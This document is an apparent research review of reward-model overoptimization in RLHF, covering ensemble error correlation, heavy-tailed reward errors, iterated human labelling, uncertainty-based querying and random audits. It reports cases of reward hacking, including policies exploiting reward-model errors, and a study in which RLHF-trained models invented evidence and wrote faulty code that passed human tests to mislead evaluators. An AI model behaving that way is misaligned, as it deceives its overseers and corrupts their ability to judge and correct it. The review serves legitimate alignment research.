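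### The part of the error that disagreement misses

Afrin and Shihab (2026), whose small DPO pilot was inconclusive, model shared errors by writing each judge's score as the sum of the response's true quality, an offset, and an error. The offset is the same for every response to a prompt, so it can't affect which response wins, but the error varies between responses and can change the winner.

Let J be the number of judges, σ² the variance of each judge's error, and ρ the average correlation between two judges' errors. The error in the ensemble's mean score then has variance

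v = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the judges have the same offset, the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores for one response, is

D = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The sum of v and D is always σ². Averaging reduces the part of the error that judges don't share, which is also the part that makes them disagree. An error that all the judges share raises v and leaves D unchanged.

For example, with five judges, an error variance of 1, a correlation of 0.5 and no offset, v is 0.6 and D is 0.4. These values arise, for instance, when all five judges share an error on each response with variance 0.5 and each judge also has a separate error with variance 0.5. Averaging the judges keeps all of the shared variance and a fifth of the separate variance, so v is 0.5 + 0.1.

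Selection then favours responses with positive errors. If the ensemble picks the best of K candidates, its mean score overstates the winner's quality by an expected amount of at most

√(2v log K)

The winner's error can't exceed the largest of the K mean errors, so the proof bounds the expected value of that maximum. For any positive number t, the expected maximum is at most (1/t) log(Σ E[e^(tz)]), where z is a candidate's mean error and the sum runs over the candidates. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance v, each term in the sum is at most e^(t²v/2). This gives an upper bound of (log K)/t + tv/2, which is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v), where it equals the formula above.

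The table applies the formula to ensembles of different sizes, with the same error variance and correlation.

| Judges | Variance of mean error, v | Expected disagreement, D | Bound for 16 candidates | Bound for 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, increasing the number of judges from five to 100 lowers the bound for 1,000 candidates only from 2.9 to 2.6, because adding judges doesn't reduce the half of the variance that they share. If the errors were independent, 100 judges would lower the bound to 0.4. Even an unlimited number of the correlated judges would be only as accurate as two independent ones.

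These are upper limits on the overstatement. With five judges and Gaussian errors, the expected largest error among 1,000 independent candidates is about 2.5. The winner's error is usually smaller because its quality also helps it win. The limit on quality lost relative to the best available candidate is twice as large.

No analysis of the judges' scores alone can measure the shared error. Suppose all five judges give a long answer 8 points and a short one 6. The long answer may be worth 8, or it may be worth 5 and all the judges may overrate long answers by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, and the judges' disagreement is zero. Afrin and Shihab prove that the same ambiguity exists for any shared error that varies between responses. Telling the cases apart requires either evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a person's label or a program that checks the answer, or an assumption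 about what kinds of error are possible.

Asking people to label the comparisons where judges disagree most can reduce disagreement much more than it reduces error. In the five-judge example, suppose that retraining on these labels reduces each judge's separate error variance from 0.5 to 0.1 but leaves the shared error unchanged. Disagreement falls by 80 percent, from 0.40 to 0.08, but the variance of the mean error falls by only 13 percent, from 0.60 to 0.52. A developer who used disagreement to track progress would greatly overestimate the improvement. In practice, some of the labels would probably also correct shared errors, but disagreement would not have identified which labels would do so.

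The model understates how useful uncertainty estimates can be in one respect. If the errors are Gaussian and have the same variances and correlations for every response, disagreement about a response is independent of the error in its mean score, so penalizing disagreement only adds noise to the reward. Uncertainty estimates are useful when responses that tend to have larger errors also have more disagreement. Gleave and Irving's results suggest that this link exists but is weak.

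The analysis also assumes that the K candidates come from a fixed distribution, or that its assumptions about errors still hold after each new proposal. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that the second condition can fail when the policy trains against the judges. Training can move the policy towards kinds of responses where the judges' shared errors are larger, so the numbers in the table may understate the risk in reinforcement learning.

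### Audits of real judges

Afrin and Shihab also measured how much the errors of real reward models overlap. They used five reward models as judges, three based on DeBERTa (a small Microsoft language model), one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Two small language models wrote the candidate responses, and they used a separate Llama-based reward model's scores as a proxy for true quality.

A panel of four judges from all three families was only about as accurate as 1.5 judges with independent errors. Compared with a single DeBERTa judge choosing among 32 candidates, the panel reduced overstatement by 33 percent for one candidate writer and 46 percent for the other, but it reduced the loss of quality relative to the best candidate by only 10 and 16 percent. An ensemble can therefore make its scores more realistic without choosing much better responses. The comparison covered one single judge and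 one panel, so part of the difference may come from the particular judges used.

The figure of 1.5 may also be too low, because errors in the reference score look like errors that all the judges share. If the true v is 0.6 and the reference score has independent noise with variance 0.3, the measured v is 0.9, while disagreement stays the same. Two reference scores with independent errors solve this problem. If the judges' errors are measured against each reference, the covariance of the two sets of measurements estimates the variance without the references' noise. In simulations, this estimate came within 0.002 of the correct variance of 0.625.

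Finding two suitable reference models is difficult. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers most need a reward model. On those prompts, one model tended to rate highly what the other rated low.

A second audit avoided this difficulty by using mathematics problems with known answers. The team tested all 31 panels that could be formed from the five judges, with each panel choosing among 32 candidate answers. On 120 test problems, the candidate with the highest mean score across all five judges was correct 10.0 percent of the time. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single judge (95 percent interval, 0.3 to 5.8). Perfect selection would have been correct about 37 percent of the time.

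Using the judges' disagreement added very little. The minimum score and an uncertainty penalty each picked a correct answer on 13 of 120 problems (10.8 percent), one more than the mean. None of the rules was reliably better than the mean at finding correct answers. The candidates came from a model with 360 million parameters that was correct on only 3 percent of its attempts, so the audit had little power to detect small differences.

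Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee without a Gaussian assumption. They estimate the error variance from pairs of responses, add a margin for sampling error, and use the known range of the scores to limit how extreme an error can be. With 80 pairs, the margin was about 0.61, far larger than the typical variance estimate of 0.017, so the guarantee ruled out nothing. They calculate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

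### Rare errors with enormous scores

The bound on overstatement fails if the reward model occasionally makes extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso analysed this case for policies trained with a KL penalty in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every c > 0, the probability of exceeding a value t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−ct). A distribution where this probability falls as 1/t³ is heavy-tailed, unlike a normal distribution, which has light tails.

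Heavy tails allow a policy to earn a very high average reward while staying close to the reference model, by nearly always writing ordinary responses and rarely writing an extremely overrated one. The table shows two such policies that each raise the average reward by at least about 10. It gives their KL divergence for two cases, where a response from the reference model scores above t with probability 1/t³ or e^(−t).

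| Reward of the overrated responses | How often the policy writes them | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| At least 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, making the overrated responses rarer and more extreme reduces the KL divergence almost to zero without lowering the average reward, but with the light tail it barely changes the divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, policies exist with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors, the average quality of these policies approaches a level no higher than the reference model's. They do not prove that training will find such policies.

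An ensemble of reward models can catch an inflated score when its members disagree. Suppose one of five models wrongly gives a response 5,000 points and the others give it 0. The mean is still 1,000, but the minimum is 0, and penalizing variance lowers the score sharply. If all five models wrongly give the response 5,000 points, no rule for combining their scores can detect the mistake.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous, but the others looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. A language model that wrote the best sequence they found 1 percent of the time would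 have increased KL divergence by 13.35 units and average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse cases, but these results suggest that a few enormous errors are not the usual cause of overoptimization.

Light-tailed errors are not enough to prevent overoptimization, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, reducing the KL penalty raises average quality without limit. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall instead. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors are not independent of quality, since the features that produce high errors also make a response worse.

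Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 on responses with quality between −1 and 1, and it makes no errors on the rest. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But nearly all responses with very high scores are mediocre ones with large positive errors, so demanding a higher score eventually stops improving quality. An accurate uncertainty estimate, 2 for the mediocre responses and 0 for the others, would solve this problem, but they did not test whether any real estimate is that informative.

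### Following the estimates through training

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagree more as a policy changes. In experiments on Reddit summaries, they sampled five responses per prompt every 2,000 steps and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, most with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining. Disagreement was therefore some warning that the policy's responses were becoming unlike the reward models' training data, although it did not prevent the five flaws.

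Ono and colleagues tracked how often a reward model agreed with the gold model on the policy's own responses. With ordinary training, its accuracy fell towards 50 percent, the level of guessing, as the KL divergence grew, and the share of responses whose advantage had the wrong sign increased. SignCert-PO, which gives less weight to advantages whose signs are easy to reverse, kept the policy on responses where the reward model was more accurate, but its accuracy there was still only around 60 percent.

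They also repeated their test with noisy reward-model parameters at each saved checkpoint to see whether Δ, their measure of how robust an advantage's sign is, remained informative. The correlation between Δ and how often the sign stayed the same was stable throughout, under both ordinary training and SignCert-PO.

Δ therefore continued to predict how the reward model would respond to noise in its own parameters, but it may not have continued to predict which signs were correct. A reward model that has firmly learned to favour long summaries will still favour them after small changes to its parameters, and Δ will be large for the longest summaries. Ono and colleagues found that signs with a larger Δ agreed more often with the gold model, but they measured this on responses from the starting policy. Repeating the comparison at later checkpoints would test whether Δ still predicts which signs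 are correct after the policy has been optimized.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution before reinforcement learning can make overoptimization worse. The caution came from a large β in DPO, which is supposed to keep the policy close to its reference model, rather than from a penalty on uncertainty. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy with three values of β, then optimized each version against three small reward models and measured its accuracy on mathematics problems. Their measure of damage, which adds up how far the reward rose relative to accuracy over the run, was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 for the low, middle and high β. Average disagreement between the reward models also increased with β, from 1.80 to 2.03 and 2.09.

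Three settings are too few to establish a trend. Chance alone would put three results in increasing order one time in six, so a rank test can't justify the reported significance of p < 0.05. Some of the measurements also conflict with the proposed explanation:

- Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the policy less varied, but its entropy before reinforcement learning was between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three cases.
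- Less varied responses were supposed to be unfamiliar to the reward models. The responses of the high-β policy were in fact closer to the reward models' training data.
- The gap between reward and accuracy was negative for most of training, which by their own definition means that the reward rose less than accuracy did. Their measure of damage ignores negative values.

In the low-β run, the gap reached about −3 million. The calculation divides rewards by their starting values, so a starting value near zero may have produced this number. The rise in disagreement on familiar responses would be worth investigating if other teams could reproduce it, but the experiment is weak evidence that caution causes overoptimization.

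### Delaying overoptimization

Ensembles miss errors that their members share, but they may still delay overoptimization. Afrin and Shihab's formula roughly estimates the delay. With an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the bound on overstatement reaches 2.4 at 16 candidates for a single judge, about 100 for five judges, and 256 for an unlimited number. The corresponding KL divergence is 1.8 for one judge, 3.6 for five, and at most 4.5 for any number. Judges with less correlated errors would allow a longer delay, which is consistent with the advantage of different pretraining in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

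The experiments support the claim that ensembles delay overoptimization, but it is less clear that their uncertainty estimates contribute. Eisenstein and colleagues, and Afrin and Shihab in both of their audits, found that averaging several scores helped by itself. Neither team found that penalizing disagreement added much. The best evidence that it helps comes from the reinforcement learning experiments by Coste and colleagues, in which the variance penalty clearly outperformed the mean. But their labels came from a gold reward model, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels for two of their tasks and found more overoptimization with ensembles than Coste and colleagues did.

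The delay is also not guaranteed, since Ono and colleagues' penalized ensembles did poorly on Reddit summaries. The ensemble members shared a base model, so their errors probably overlapped heavily. Pretraining each member separately might have helped, but it costs far more than adding heads or adapters to one model, and few developers could afford it at the scale of current language models.

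## Can fresh human labels keep the reward model reliable as the policy changes?

Fresh labels can correct a reward model's errors on the current policy's responses, and in simulations they have prevented the worst overoptimization. But further training changes the responses again, so developers have to keep collecting labels and schedule labeling around the training run.

### What repeated rounds achieve

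In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback. Optimization pushes the policy towards high reward scores. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that the updates were meant to fix reward models that were unreliable at those scores, where they had little training data.

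Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with simulated labels. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled them. They then trained a new reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even when the team trained the reward model on only the newest 1,000 comparisons. That reward model had no more labels than the first one, so the improvement came from labelling responses that were more relevant.

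Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better still, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Much of this advantage probably came from the pool's size, which reached 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. When the team drew a constant-size sample from all rounds, the results were only slightly better than with the newest comparisons alone.

The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Average scores showed only part of the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the reward model's scores and the gold scores, the two moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round.

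New labels could not fix a policy that had already overoptimized. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model worked best. When training continued from the latest policy, that policy overoptimized in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which leaves few better ones for reinforcement learning to reinforce. Starting from a mixture of old and new parameters helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

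### Getting more out of old labels

Some of the benefit of fresh labels may be available without asking anyone. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the original comparisons but give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight of a comparison is

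w = π(y⁺)π(y⁻) / (π₀(y⁺)π₀(y⁻))

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the policy that wrote the labelled responses, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the preferred response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5.

Weighting matters because a reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly, so it will make errors on some responses. Ordinary training keeps those errors small on the starting policy's responses, and even unlimited labels on those responses would not produce the best possible model for a later policy. Weighting reduces errors on the current policy's responses in exchange for larger errors elsewhere.

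The weights can become so large that a few comparisons dominate the training. If the current policy makes each word of two 50-word responses 10 percent more likely, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. In Ackermann and colleagues' error bound, the error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, while the part due to random sampling shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest possible weight were ten times larger, keeping that part the same would therefore require 100 times as many labels.

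To avoid this, they raise the weights to the power of 0.001 in their language-model experiments, which turns 13,800 into 1.01. They also use a second method to limit the weights. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a gold reward model preferred the policy's response to a reference answer.

| Policy and task | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward model throughout | Reward model retrained twice |
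|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, summaries | 31.6 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, chat | 39.3 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

These are large gains for no extra labels, although only the first row averages several runs. The weights probably explain little of them, since such small powers make all comparisons count almost equally. The method also makes the latest policy the reference model for the KL penalty at each retraining, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. In a single-run test on summaries, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent. The full method reached 68.6 percent with one retraining and 71.7 percent with two.

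Retraining may also help just because the new model makes different accidental errors from the ones the policy has learned to exploit. Comparing it with a model retrained without the weights would show how much the weights contribute. A team that pays for fresh labels should check that retraining with them works better than retraining with the old ones.

Ackermann and colleagues continued training from the latest policy at each stage and saw improvement, whereas Wolf and colleagues found that this failed. The strength of the KL penalty may explain the difference. Its coefficient was 0.05 in Ackermann's experiments and 0.0001 in Wolf's. The two sets of rewards may be on different scales, but the much weaker penalty probably let each policy go further wrong before the next reward model was ready.

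Fresh labels can teach the reward model about behavior that never appeared in the old responses, which reweighting can't do. If none of the old responses contains an invented citation, no choice of weights can teach the reward model that people dislike invented citations.

### Fitting people into a training run

A person may take minutes or days to answer a query, while the policy can write thousands of responses in that time. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) handled this delay in simulated robotics by asking a fixed number of questions at regular intervals and training the robot on the current reward model's scores between sessions. Human feedback also prevented a form of reward hacking. A simulated walker trained on a hand-written reward earned the maximum score but walked on one leg, while another trained on 200 comparisons made by the researchers walked on both.

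While a label is pending, the system has three main options. It can use the current score, as *PEBBLE* does, but it asked for a label because that score was uncertain. It can use a pessimistic score, which limits the damage if the response is bad but slows learning if it is good. Or it can hold the response back until the label arrives. Asghari and colleagues do this for every batch of 64, updating the reward model on the new labels before using the queried responses to update the policy.

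Pausing training to wait for labels is easy with a simulated labeller, and it may also be practical with people. At five minutes per comparison, 64 people working in parallel could label 20,000 comparisons in about 26 hours, spread over 313 pauses. With eight people, the pauses would add up to about nine days. If the policy keeps training instead, some labels will be for responses it no longer writes. These still improve the reward model but are less relevant to the current policy.

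A label on a comparison records only which response was better, so it can't replace the missing reward. The system still needs a score from the updated reward model, and a single label may hardly change that score.

A fixed uncertainty threshold sends every response above it to a person, so the number of questions depends on the policy. Suppose labellers can answer 200 questions a day and the threshold produces 150. The policy then learns a new style, and the number rises to 600. After five days, 2,000 questions are waiting, which is ten days of work. The sudden rise is a useful warning, but the system needs a rule for handling it, such as pausing the policy's training or ranking the questions.

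A fixed label budget makes staffing predictable. *PEBBLE* and Wolf and colleagues both use one, but it means labellers get as many questions when the policy has barely changed as when it has changed a lot. A sensible compromise is to set a budget for each round, save unused labels for later, and treat a rise in the number of cases above the uncertainty threshold as a reason to stop and investigate. The threshold needs checking after every update because retraining can change the scale of the uncertainty estimates.

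Retraining from scratch gives old and new comparisons equal influence, but it takes more computation as the data accumulate. With 1,000 new comparisons per round and one pass over the data each round, four rounds of retraining on the pooled data process 10,000 comparisons, while updating one model on only the new data processes 4,000. Asghari and colleagues chose continual updates because frequent retraining from scratch would have taken too much computation. A model updated only on the latest batch may get worse on earlier kinds of response, but developers can reduce this risk by mixing in old comparisons.

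Updating the reward model more often can give worse results. Ackermann and colleagues got their best results by retraining after every 100,000 training samples rather than every 50,000 or 25,000. They suspect the cause is PPO's second network, which predicts the expected reward. They reset it whenever the reward model changes, and its predictions are poor until it has relearned. Asghari and colleagues' policy update doesn't use such a network, which may be why updating after every 64 labels worked for them.

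Stored rewards become outdated whenever the reward model changes. *PEBBLE* trains on a large store of the robot's past behaviour, so the same movement could have a reward of 5 from an early model and 1 from a later one. To prevent this, *PEBBLE* recalculates all the stored rewards after each update. In a test with 1,400 labels on a four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards improved performance considerably.

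Rescoring matters less for language models trained with PPO or GRPO, because these algorithms mostly learn from newly generated responses. But the system still needs to rescore any stored responses it reuses and any delayed ones, including those that waited for a label.

### What chosen cases leave out

Labels on uncertain cases give a misleading estimate of the reward model's overall accuracy. Suppose the model is uncertain about 100 of 1,000 pairs. It predicts the human choice correctly for 60 percent of those and for 95 percent of the other 900, so its overall accuracy is 91.5 percent. If people label the 100 uncertain pairs and 25 random pairs from the rest, the expected accuracy on the labelled pairs is 67 percent.

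Weighting corrects the estimate by counting each of the 25 random pairs as 36 pairs, so the weighted accuracy is again 91.5 percent on average. The estimate is noisy because one mistaken label among the 25 changes it by 3.6 points. But without those 25 labels, no weighting could correct the estimate, because there would be no evidence about the confident pairs.

Choosing a pair for its uncertainty doesn't change which response people prefer, so a reward model that could represent human preferences exactly would still learn them correctly. A real reward model can't represent them exactly, so it will best fit the kinds of pairs that people label most. Including some random pairs in the training data and giving them higher weights keeps the model accurate on ordinary responses.

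The most serious gap is that querying by uncertainty misses the reward model's confident mistakes, including errors that all members of an ensemble share. Uncertainty is low in these cases, so a threshold never sends them to a person, however large the labelling budget is. Labels on similar responses might still happen to correct them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide some evidence from simulated decision problems. Their method repairs a human-written reward function by comparing the current policy with a trusted reference policy. They compared it with a method that learned a reward function from scratch, using an ensemble of five reward models and requesting labels for the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. After two updates, repair did much better on three of the four problems and about equally well on the fourth, controlling motorway traffic. The ensemble method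 was also unstable on several problems, sometimes getting worse after receiving more labels. The results are averages over three runs.

One of the problems was to water every tomato in a small grid. After 1,800 comparisons, the ensemble method had learned that entering a square with a tomato was good. This fitted the comparisons, in which runs that visited more tomato squares always won. But the policy earned a high learned reward by staying on one square, even though only the first visit to each tomato counted in the task.

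Repair had the advantage of starting from a human-written reward function, so a fairer comparison is with a third method, which started from the same function but chose its questions by the disagreement among three models. In the tomato problem, the human-written function wrongly rewarded standing at a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes look watered. The policy went straight to the sprinkler, passing three tomatoes on the way. Comparisons between the policy's own runs favoured those that visited more of these three tomatoes, so the correction raised the reward in that part of the grid. The policy never explored the rest of the grid, so none of the questions that the third method could rank by uncertainty involved a better route.

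Comparisons with a reference policy helped because they included behaviour that the current policy no longer produced. The rule for updating the reward function discouraged changes where the original function had ranked a pair correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, the rule favoured lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better one's. Without this rule, the system overvalued whatever the reference policy did.

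Even then, the repair did not always last. In a simulation of insulin treatment, training a policy on the repaired reward for longer than usual eventually made the policy perform worse.

### Auditing at random

A random audit can find confident mistakes because it ignores the uncertainty estimates. People check responses drawn at random from those that the current policy writes, including ones that the reward model scores with confidence. If a share f of all responses contains a mistake, the probability that n checks find none is

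(1 − f)ⁿ

If the error rate were 1 percent, 300 random checks would find no mistakes with probability 0.049. If they find none, the error rate is therefore below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. After n clean checks the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean checks, or 250 hours of work at five minutes each.

This result applies only to the policy as it was when it wrote the audited responses. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model overrates by 3 points, and rewards are otherwise equal. An audit of 300 responses has a 74 percent chance of missing the flaw. If the KL penalty coefficient is 0.5, the policy that maximizes the training objective multiplies the odds of the flawed response by e⁶, or about 403. The flaw would then appear in 29 percent of responses. A second audit at that point would almost certainly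 find it, so the timing of audits matters as well as their size.

Zero errors is a realistic audit result only for clear-cut mistakes, such as an invented citation. People often disagree about which of two responses is better, so a preference audit should measure calibration instead. In a random sample of 300 pairs where the reward model gives its predicted human choice a probability of 0.95, about 15 disagreements with the human labels are normal. Forty would be strong evidence that the model is overconfident.

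In some of these comparisons, one response should come from an earlier policy or the reference model. If the current policy writes everything as a list, comparing two of its responses won't show whether people would prefer a paragraph. The audit sample can also show changes in style directly. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the share of answers in list format rose from 8 to about 50 percent, which in a sample of 300 would be an increase from 24 lists to about 150.

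### When people make the same mistake

More labels don't help if people consistently prefer the wrong response. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long texts. The team knew the correct answers. RLHF made the model better at convincing people that its answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on the reading questions and 18.3 percent on the programming problems.

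On the reading questions, the trained model sometimes selected or invented evidence for a wrong answer. On the programming problems, it wrote faulty code that passed the tests people had designed, and its code was harder to read. People gave honest labels, but they didn't have enough time or evidence to find the mistakes.

If people consistently make the same mistake, more labels can reduce a reward model's uncertainty without correcting its scores. Suppose people choose a persuasive wrong answer over a correct one 70 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the wrong answer's reward settles log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, above the correct one's. The standard error of the 70 percent figure is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 labels on such comparisons and about 0.5 with 10,000. By then the epistemic uncertainty has nearly disappeared, so the system stops querying humans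 even though the reward model still scores the wrong answer higher.

Audits have the same weakness. If reviewers notice only half of the mistakes, 300 checks that find no mistakes put the error rate below about 2 percent instead of 1 percent. If training makes mistakes harder to notice, audit results can look just as good while the policy gets worse. Developers can measure how often reviewers miss mistakes by including responses whose correctness is already known and tracking how many of the wrong ones reviewers accept. If reviewers accept many, fewer but more careful checks by specialists with more time and better tools may be more useful than thousands of quick comparisons.

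### What is known about developers' practice

Wolf and colleagues say that industry has widely adopted repeated retraining, but their examples include InstructGPT and Bai and colleagues' work, both from 2022. InstructGPT's developers didn't use uncertainty to choose which comparisons people would label.

Experiments by Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind are closer to a current developer's setting. The prompts came from an internal collection that the company routinely uses to train models after pretraining. But a reward model supplied the labels, so the experiments don't show how the company uses human labellers.

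None of this work shows whether developers collected human labels during reinforcement learning for their 2025 and 2026 models, or whether they used a reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses people saw. Evidence of repeated labelling would answer only the first question, because a developer can collect new labels every week and still choose the comparisons at random.
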